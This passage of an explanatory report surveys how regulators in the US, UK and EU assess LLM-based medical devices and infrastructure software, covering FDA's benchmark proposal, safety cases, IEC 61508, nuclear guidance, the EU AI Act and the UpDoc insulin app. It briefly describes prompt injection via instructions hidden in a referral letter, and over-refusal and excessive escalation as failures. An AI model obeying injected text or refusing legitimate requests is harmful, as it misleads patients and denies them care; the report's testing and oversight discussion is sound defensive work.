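Once a product counts as a device, the manufacturer must follow FDA's quality system rules and, for most products above the lowest risk class, get authorisation before sale. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper about how it should judge an LLM at that stage.

The paper is not draft or final guidance. FDA says the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for evidence in future applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the interim, FDA made policy through individual decisions, so its December 2025 clearance of UpDoc's LLM product may matter more for now than anything in the paper.

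The paper's risk framework plots the scale of autonomy described earlier against the harm from relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an answer. FDA also counts advice to seek either too much or too little care as an error, so an assistant would not get credit for caution if it sent everybody to the emergency department.

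*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the established risk standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, autonomy stands in for probability, because greater autonomy leaves fewer people able to stop an error. Covington points out that FDA has not explained how positions on the grid relate to its three existing device classes, or how much evidence each position would require.

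#### Ten elements of a benchmark

FDA's competency-based evaluation would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with scoring rules fixed in advance. The benchmarks would test the finished product, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The manufacturer of a hybrid system would therefore get credit for errors that the control layer catches and be responsible for any that the layer introduces.

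Innolitics lists the ten elements from which FDA would choose according to the device's purpose and risk:

| Group | Element | What a test might probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How long the device takes to escalate as a patient gets worse |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Whether a user can draw it into other tasks |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is contested |
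| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Drug interactions and current guidelines |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Dosing by weight or kidney function, and unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Coercive language, or explanations a patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs and reworded questions |
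| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Different dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | Human checks before irreversible actions |

A test of whether the device stays in scope would include deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in text that the LLM will read, such as a referral letter. Testers would also try emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually drift from the device's purpose. Refusing legitimate requests would also count as a failure, so a device with a very strict filter could pass the attack tests and still fail on refusals, as the external filter in Ahn and Kim's experiment might have done.

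To check reproducibility, testers would repeat the same input, reword it, reorder its parts and continue the conversation for many turns. A deterministic mode would help only with the exact repeats, because "I feel dizzy after my tablet" and "my tablet makes me dizzy" are different inputs and may get different answers. A control layer can protect against this if the medical decision depends on a few recorded facts and the LLM extracts the same facts from both sentences.

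The agentic element covers devices that plan several steps and use tools. Testers would check whether the device keeps its plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before doing something it can't undo. Closed action sets directly address the first check, and approval tokens address the third. Tool failures are harder to detect because a tool can return a wrong answer in the correct format. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that much agentic software in hospitals, such as software for coordinating care, may not be a device. FDA is concerned with agents that control another device or take clinically significant action.

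#### Confirmation in clinical settings

A device that passed its benchmarks might still fail with real patients, so FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on inputs from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it in a working clinic but hides its outputs from the people giving care.
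- **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors.
- **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
- **A prospective study** follows patients whose care involves the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes FDA's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", rather than expecting it to be perfect. That standard seems fair for a single consultation, but a widely sold device would repeat its faults in every hospital that used it, as a wrong dosing table would.

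#### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring afterwards

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, which advises manufacturers and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, months before launch. Monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted, including those that follow a supplier's change to the foundation model. This argument is reasonable for common, mild errors but much weaker for rare, severe ones. If a device makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses and clinicians review 1% of its outputs, they will on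 average see the first such error after a million uses, by which time it will have happened about 100 times.

Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

A manufacturer can already ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes to a device with the tests each must pass. Hall Render observes that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify far enough in advance. For a hybrid system, the manufacturer can describe next year's update to a dosing table quite precisely, but can say little about a foundation model that another company hasn't built yet. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite.

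### Disagreements in the comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

Business groups mostly object to the vagueness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them, with worked examples. Otherwise, two manufacturers could describe similar devices differently, and FDA's reviewers would have no common standard. The Chamber also fears that the grid will become an unofficial classification system, with sharp jumps in burden that encourage companies to design around the boundaries. It opposes presuming that products for patients are riskier, because a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is unlike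 one that changes a medication today.

The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability. It proposes testing specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, and reporting where the device is unreliable. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports related doubts among some lawyers about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Lenz, writing before the deadline, considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation new names for ordinary verification and validation. Her more serious complaint is that FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should write the design requirements for a product with variable outputs, although those requirements determine what counts as passing.

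The other main dispute is over who should be responsible for these products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the makers to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Hospitals took the same position on monitoring in comments on an earlier FDA request. Healthcare Dive reported that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor these products. This is a practical problem for relying on monitoring after sale, because much of the evidence about failures is in hospital records.

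### Safety cases in the United Kingdom

England requires hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to meet NHS clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product, whether or not the software is a medical device. Both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

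Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in clinical risk. The organisation keeps a hazard log and produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the insulin assistant, one entry in the manufacturer's log might be that the LLM records 168 when the patient wrote 68. The entry would give the likely harm, the control (the software asks the patient to confirm the number), the test results for that control and the remaining risk. The hospital would add its own hazards, such as having no nurse on duty at weekends to approve the changes that the software holds for approval.

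A deterministic layer fits easily into a safety case, because the manufacturer can test each rule separately and use it as a control for a named hazard. But neither standard prescribes a design. A clinical safety officer could accept measured performance as evidence, or reject a rule-based product if the manufacturer hadn't thought through its hazards.

Medical devices in Great Britain must also meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Since 2023, MHRA has held that a general-purpose LLM is not a medical device, but that one a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose probably is. Much medical software is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, and MHRA has planned since 2022 to move much of it into higher classes.

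NHS England's most specific guidance on LLM tools concerns ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The guidance, published in April 2025, states that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device, and that suppliers are expected to meet the clinical safety standards. In June 2025 NHS England warned that non-compliant scribes were widely used, and in January 2026 it opened a registry of suppliers, who certify their own compliance. In the United States, however, Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside FDA's jurisdiction.

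MHRA is also working on longer-term rules. Since 2024, its AI Airlock programme has let companies test ways of producing regulatory evidence under supervision, and the test cases have included LLM products. In September 2025, MHRA set up a national commission that is due to recommend a new framework for AI in health care in 2026. The commission's recommendations will not bind manufacturers until ministers or MHRA put them into effect.

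### Medical device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for decision support that a clinician can review. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive that software was a medical device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists interaction warnings for clinicians among its examples of exempt software, so a product that is exempt in the US can need certification in the EU.

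Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the software can be sold. The asthma tool would therefore probably need a certificate in the EU, although it is exempt in the United States. The insulin assistant would be in a higher class because a wrong dose can be fatal.

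The manufacturer must also produce a clinical evaluation, monitor the device after sale and involve the notified body in substantial changes. Switching to a new foundation model would be hard to present as a minor change. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for many AI devices.

Two of the regulation's general safety requirements are directly relevant to hybrid designs. One requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings and training. A company that could block a dangerous dose in code would therefore struggle to justify relying on a warning that tells users to check the answer.

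The EU Medical Device Regulation comes closest of these laws to demanding determinism. It requires software devices to be designed to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". The British regulations take a similar requirement from the older EU directive. The EU regulation does not define repeatability, but the link to intended use suggests that a device must perform its task consistently, not that it must produce identical text, which would rule out an LLM with built-in randomness. On that reading, a device could word a summary differently each time, but it could not give different insulin doses for the same patient and readings. A manufacturer can meet the requirement by computing the dose in ordinary software, though the law does not prescribe a method.

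In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including how it classifies software. The proposal changes nothing for manufacturers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### Requirements and their status

| Requirement | Where | Status | Does it demand deterministic behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria for exempt decision support | US | Binding | No |
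| Quality system, and authorisation before sale for most devices above the lowest class | US | Binding | No |
| FDA's interpretation of the criteria, including its policy on single recommendations | US | Advisory | No |
| Two risk axes, ten benchmark elements and clinical confirmation | US | Proposed, for discussion only | No, but tests would measure reproducibility |
| Less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring | US | Proposed, for discussion only | No |
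| Hazard log, safety case and clinical safety officer (DCB0129 and DCB0160) | England | Binding | No |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Great Britain | Binding | Repeatability in line with intended use, by any method |
| NHS England guidance on ambient scribes | England | Advisory | No |
| Higher risk classes for much medical software | Great Britain | Proposed | No |
| Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11 | EU | Binding | Repeatability in line with intended use, by any method |
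| Revised software classes | EU | Proposed | No |

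## What infrastructure authorities and safety standards require

Water and electricity utilities can usually install new control software without a product regulator's approval, because most industrial software has no equivalent of the FDA's premarket review. Nuclear sites are the main exception. Elsewhere, an LLM agent has to satisfy the utility's own engineers, who draw on government security advice, international safety standards and, in the European Union, the AI Act.

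### Where an LLM sits in a plant

Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as those of a dam or a water treatment plant. They often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery up to the head office. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies used this model to show where AI typically appears:

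| Level | What is there | Typical or possible AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Control screens and supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance predictions, and recommendations to operators |
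| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of exported plant data |

The table describes common practice and doesn't rule out other arrangements. The Greek control-room assistant falls between levels because its users are operators, but its LLM works from a copy of the measurements and could run in a business network.

CISA prefers "push-based" connections, in which the plant network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network. For data going to a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer through an audited staging area. An LLM at the receiving end of a one-way link can't open a valve, whatever it writes and whatever an attacker hides in its input. In one respect this protects better than a rule that rejects bad commands, because nobody has to anticipate them. The floor rule also depends on the LLM having no other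 route to action, and a one-way link ensures this, except that a person could still read the LLM's answer and act on it.

### The advice against LLM safety decisions

CISA's strongest statement about LLMs is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that a hallucination would give operators false information. "Safety" here always means physical safety, not data security.

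CISA is concerned about safety decisions that come from a learned model, not about automatic safety decisions in general. Many plants already rely on safety instrumented systems, which are separate sensors and controllers that shut a process down when a measurement crosses a limit. CISA counts some of these systems as a kind of AI that does not learn from data.

CISA's advice does not clearly cover hybrid systems. Suppose an LLM proposes pump speeds, and fixed rules reject any speed that could burst a pipe. The rules make the safety decision about speed, which seems to follow the advice. But a pipe can also burst if a pump changes speed too quickly, and if the rules check only the speed, the LLM in effect makes the safety decision about how fast to change it. An assessor therefore has to check whether the rules fully cover each hazard.

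### Oversight and failsafes

The last of CISA's four principles is based on the view that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Under this principle, a company should list every AI component and everything that relies on one, log their inputs and outputs, and define a known good state to which engineers can restore the plant. The company should log the AI under its own identity, separate from ordinary user and machine accounts, so that an investigator can tell who or what took each action.

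How closely people need to supervise the AI depends on what it can do. If it only makes recommendations, the company can handle them through its existing change procedure. CISA gives the example of a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The system can read plant data but not write it, and a simple statistical check flags predictions that look abnormal. Ideally, the results appear on the operators' usual screens.

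CISA urges more caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. It advises companies to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This effectively rules out LLMs for fast processes. Some equipment needs a correction in less than the two seconds or so that the LLM in the Greek assistant takes to reply, and an operator would still have to read the reply.

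A company should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, and ensure every process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Adding AI creates new ways for the plant to fail, so the company's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. This fallback resembles Simplex, with the conventional automation as the simple controller. It works only while someone maintains that automation and the staff can still run the plant by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills, and suggests training people to check the AI's outputs against other sensors or their own senses.

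CISA also encourages companies to try tools that explain a model's decisions, but considers it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT.

This guidance isn't legally binding, and the agencies don't specifically ask for a deterministic control layer. But they say error-checking can help keep an AI agent's outputs within expected bounds, and the conventional automation they want as a fallback is mostly rule-following software. A company with a good control layer would satisfy much of the guidance, but so would one that gave its LLM read-only access to data and had an engineer review every suggestion.

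### Functional safety and IEC 61508

CISA's guidance doesn't specify how reliable a shutdown system has to be. Functional safety, the discipline of making sure that protective equipment works when needed, covers that question. The basic functional safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as applicable to every industry and to both hardware and software.

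The standard sets out a safety life cycle. The company identifies the hazards, decides how far it must reduce each risk, and assigns that reduction to particular safety functions, such as "close the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full". It then builds, tests and maintains those functions, and reassesses them whenever something changes. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which corresponds to a range of failure probabilities:

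| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

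Take an invented tank of dangerous liquid. The pump controller fails about once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless a level switch closes the inlet valve. The company decides that it can tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years. The rate of overflows is the rate of controller failures multiplied by the chance that the switch and valve fail:

1/5,000 = 1/10 × *p*

So *p* is 1 in 500, which is in the range for SIL 2.

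If a system passes *n* independent and representative tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 500 by testing therefore takes about 1,500 successes in a row, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Representative tests are easy to define for a level switch but much harder to define for an LLM that reads free text, and testing would have to start again with each new model version.

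Even a good success rate would not be enough. Unlike hardware, which fails partly at random as it wears out, software fails because somebody made a mistake in it. IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on methods for specifying, designing and testing software, which become stricter as the SIL rises. Many of these methods depend on an engineer being able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and an LLM has no such code. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

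IEC 61508 is a standard, not a law, and it gets its force from contracts, industry standards derived from it, and regulators who treat it as good practice.

### AI inside a safety function and beside it

Mariani noted in 2023 that engineers had little guidance on applying AI to functions that affect safety. ISO and IEC responded with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its published scope covers AI used inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions (ISO, 2024).

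If an LLM decided when to close the tank's inlet valve, it would be inside the safety function, and the developer would have to justify the LLM itself. TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that existing safety standards can cover, those for which additional methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no known methods are adequate. An LLM in that role would probably fall into the last group. If the LLM only ran the pump, and an ordinary switch still closed the valve, the safety function would contain no AI and engineers could apply IEC 61508 to it as usual.

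The certification company Nemko highlights three protections from the technical report: a non-AI backup, a supervisory control that constrains the AI's outputs, and several AI models that vote to reject an odd result. A deterministic control layer can provide the backup and the constraint. Voting is probably less helpful with LLMs, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The report also has an annex analysing which of IEC 61508's software techniques apply to AI, according to the contents list from Standards Australia.

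A technical report contains no requirements, so a certification body cannot certify against it. The standards bodies have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. For now, CISA considers international AI standards generally better suited to office computing than to industrial plants.

### How a safety case assigns claims

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims about its parts, each with an argument and evidence. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes mock safety cases for AI that used three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will meet them in future. The first claim is hard to support for an open-ended LLM, even before testing, because it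 is hard to define in advance a correct answer to every question.

In the tank example, the main claim is that the tank will overflow no more than once in 5,000 years. The engineer also claims that the switch and valve fail no more than once in 500 demands, and supports this with test records. A third claim, which is easier to overlook, is that the pump controller will cause a demand no more than once in ten years. If an LLM replaced the controller, the same claim would have to hold for the LLM.

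Nobody can currently support such a claim with a number. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, reports that engineers do not yet have a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. The company could claim nothing for the LLM and rely entirely on the switch and valve, but they might then need to be more reliable. Suppose the LLM makes a mistake once a year that would overfill the tank. If the switch and valve fail 1 time in 500, an overflow is likely once in 500 years, ten times as often as the company can tolerate. To meet the target, they would need a failure probability of 1 in 5,000, which means SIL 3.

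The regulators' paper describes a similar problem at a nuclear plant. An AI system that doesn't interact directly with the reactor's safety systems analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then stop unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and makes the plant depend on its safety systems more than it should.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for ONR, sets out three claims that a company could make for an AI component:

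- The system can tolerate any failure of the AI, because nothing it outputs could lead to a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
- Some hazard remains, but the AI prevents or reduces more serious ones, so the overall risk is as low as reasonably practicable (the usual test in UK safety law).

A safety case may use all three claims for different hazards. A control layer fits best with the claim that the system can tolerate any failure. If ordinary software limits the pump to settings that are safe in all circumstances, it doesn't matter which of them the LLM chooses. Adelard thinks this is feasible only for simple outputs or where there are physical constraints. An engineer can check every permitted pump speed, but not every paragraph an LLM might write to an operator.

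Adelard also points out that safe limits don't justify using the AI, since a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe. A sound control layer can make a system safe without making it useful, so to gain acceptance the company must also show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment would.

When a company claims instead that other components will prevent a hazard, it needs a way to detect the AI's failures. Software can check whether the inputs resemble the AI's training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on this. Software can also use the AI's confidence score, but Adelard says such scores are at best approximations and warns against reading them as probabilities. The staff-access system described earlier rejects any reply without a confidence score, and this warning suggests the score adds little assurance. Checking the outputs against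 safe limits is more dependable, but tighter limits reduce the AI's potential benefit. In some cases the company can avoid this trade-off by first testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin.

Detection also requires a fallback that can take over from the AI. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, because a conventional system that could do the AI's task would normally be in use already.

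### What nuclear regulators say

The joint nuclear paper grew out of an informal partnership that the three regulators formed in March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. It states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that if one of the regulators accepts an AI system, the others do not have to accept it.

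CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be, much as FDA's discussion paper did two years later. If a failure could significantly affect safety but people have time to check the output, as with a tool that helps design a safety system, the regulators want a robust process for checking that output. If there is no time to check, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must deal with its failures. They say that in some applications failure would be so serious that using AI at all would be very hard to justify.

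The three safety regulators generally prefer simple technology, because engineers can analyse how it fails. They suggest that in many applications it may be effective to pair the AI with the simplest technology that can stop the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. If conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs, an assessor may be able to trust the overall architecture without having to trust the AI. This is close to an endorsement of deterministic scaffolding, although the regulators offer it as something to consider and do not require it.

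The paper also discusses an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No specific standard covers this, so the plant would list the standards that apply to control rooms and safety software, find where AI doesn't fit them, and propose a way to manage each gap. Operators can memorise the logic circuits of their existing equipment and readily notice when one malfunctions, but they can't do this with an opaque AI system. Some may distrust it and others may stop checking it.

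#### The United Kingdom since 2024

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the site operator to show how it meets them. After a seven-month exercise with companies that want to use AI on nuclear sites, ONR (2026) concluded in May that this framework is well suited to AI, and that the safety of each application depends on its design and implementation. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing rules, but it does not treat its findings as a formal regulatory position.

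One of the applications would inspect X-ray images of welds for defects, and the other would help characterise and sort radioactive waste. Neither used an LLM, and ONR notes that it is easier for a person to validate a model that does one such task than a generative AI with many purposes, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about LLMs.

The waste-sorting proposal shows a limit of deterministic checks. The AI recognises particular items by sight, currently with about 80% accuracy, and a conventional radiation detector then verifies the items the AI has picked out. The detector can catch items the AI chose wrongly, but not those it overlooked if the detector examines only what the AI selects. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, and the developers aim to match that.

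ONR's summary of its AI research is more cautious than its announcement. According to the summary, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have serious consequences. But ONR sees signs that suitable architecture may allow companies to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. It also suggests that a site could start with strict controls around the AI and relax some of them as the site gains experience.

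Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) comes closest to placing LLMs in this scheme. It lists chat assistants for operators or designers among the systems with minimal safety risk, provided the company can show that they don't interfere with safety functions. That rating seems optimistic for a control room, and Adelard warns that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. It also rates a system as riskier when its failures are hard to detect. Its examples are plausible but wrong outputs, which would include LLM hallucinations. Adelard expects AI systems in control rooms to become justifiable only in the last phase of its programme, three to ten years away.

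#### The United States since 2024

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Matt Dennis of the NRC says in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the regulations are flexible enough, but that verifying that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them is "a little more nuanced".

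One of the gaps concerns LLMs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that companies may want LLMs to advise on radiation safety, keep track of regulations and write reports. The existing guides imply that only certified professionals may do some of these tasks, which reflects the NRC's underlying requirements. A deterministic layer would not help, because the LLM would still not be a certified professional.

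Regulators are also working together on AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise that developed a mock safety case for using AI to monitor nuclear plants in real time. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on using language software to analyse reports of events at nuclear plants, while keeping expert judgement in the process.

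### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The standards require certified human operators in the control rooms that run the grid in real time, but they don't prohibit LLMs.

NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. In the passages that the American Public Power Association quotes, NERC says it is unhelpful to debate whether operators should use these technologies, because surveys and interviews show that they already do. NERC suggests questions for decision-makers, regulators and users to ask. This advice is about AI in general and does not assess LLMs specifically, and its tone is more permissive than CISA's. The two positions are still compatible, because a grid operator could use AI to forecast demand in real time without letting an LLM make a safety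 decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, and the Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure. An LLM that decides whether a pressure reading is dangerous would probably count as a safety component, while one that summarises maintenance reports probably would not.

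Under the AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body has to assess. Under the classification rule in the previous section, that covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A device manufacturer would deal with the AI Act as part of the notified body's assessment, whereas the supplier of an infrastructure component can generally assess its own compliance.

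The main duties for high-risk systems overlap with what a control layer does, but they don't prescribe one:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, in the same order as for medical devices, with safe design first and warnings and training last.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, so that people can trace how it operated and investigate problems. A control layer's audit trail could supply most of this record.
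- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. An approval step helps only if the operator has the time and information to refuse.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform consistently at an appropriate level, withstand errors and resist attempts to manipulate it. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

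Like "repeatability" in the medical device regulation, "consistently" probably doesn't require identical wording every time, so a company could argue that its LLM meets the standard on measured performance alone. The duty to reduce risks by design would still make it awkward to leave out a simple limit in code.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 at the latest for devices. Under its December 2025 proposal on medical devices, most of these duties would also no longer apply directly to devices. The dates that apply are in the current consolidated text. Without a postponement, the infrastructure duties are already in force. Systems on the market before the relevant date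 generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, and replacing the foundation model could well count as such a change.

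## Medical systems accepted within fixed limits

UpDoc is a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and it is the closest real counterpart to the invented insulin assistant described earlier. In 2026 Utah let two other companies' AI systems take part in prescribing under temporary agreements. All three products combine fixed limits with human judgement, but they differ greatly in how much they rely on each.

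### How UpDoc divides the work

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application computes insulin instructions from the settings that the clinician has entered. It consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, which talks with the patient, and a Clinical Service. The Clinical Service's name suggests that it computes the instructions, but FDA doesn't state which part does.

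Those settings make up a treatment plan for one patient. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to low or high readings and related symptoms. At home, the patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly. The app replies with the next dose, or tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

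According to the company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, an adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction unless the clinician sets a different limit. For a patient on 30 units, the next dose would be between 24 and 36. But three increases of 20% would take the same patient to almost 52 units, and a plan may allow an increase every three days, so the maximum dose in the clinician's plan has to limit the total increase. The software can lower a dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

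UpDoc responds to symptoms according to the plan and does not try to interpret them. If a patient mentions a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This fallback is sensible because nobody can list every symptom in advance, but it works only if the software detects that the patient has mentioned a symptom.

### The comparison device and the evidence

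UpDoc reached the market by the common route of showing similarity to a device already on sale. That device, Hygieia's d-Nav System, also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes from a clinician's instructions. Patients enter data into d-Nav on a keypad. UpDoc added speech and chat, and it takes symptoms into account. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and shows that the review took less than three months.

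The company supplied software documentation at the level of detail that FDA expects when a fault could seriously harm a patient. The documentation traced each requirement from the intended use to the software, and included test results, a risk analysis and a description of the software's cybersecurity. The company also ran human factors studies in which clinicians, and patients with varying experience of technology, attempted the critical tasks. FDA concluded that both groups could complete them without errors that would compromise safety or treatment.

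There was no clinical study. That is defensible for the dose calculation, since the clinician sets the rules and engineers can test the arithmetic exhaustively, but harder to defend for the conversation, which is the main new element. FDA's summary doesn't report how often the Conversation Service records a spoken reading wrongly, although the company may have given FDA a figure in confidence. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies such errors as the main risk in this kind of design, because a deterministic calculator won't invent a dose but a language model could pass it the wrong facts.

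### Changes cleared in advance

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, so UpDoc can make certain changes without a new application. The decision summary announces six categories of change but numbers only five, and the company's summary also gives five, so "six" is probably a slip. The categories are:

- **Default settings and definitions**, such as the target range for morning glucose, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can enter, and the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar.
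- **Insulin products**, including newly approved ones, and updates to dose ranges when clinical guidelines change.
- **Dosing features**, such as counting the carbohydrate in a meal, or a sliding scale that gives a dose for each range of glucose.
- **The interface**, including new layouts and languages such as Spanish or Mandarin.
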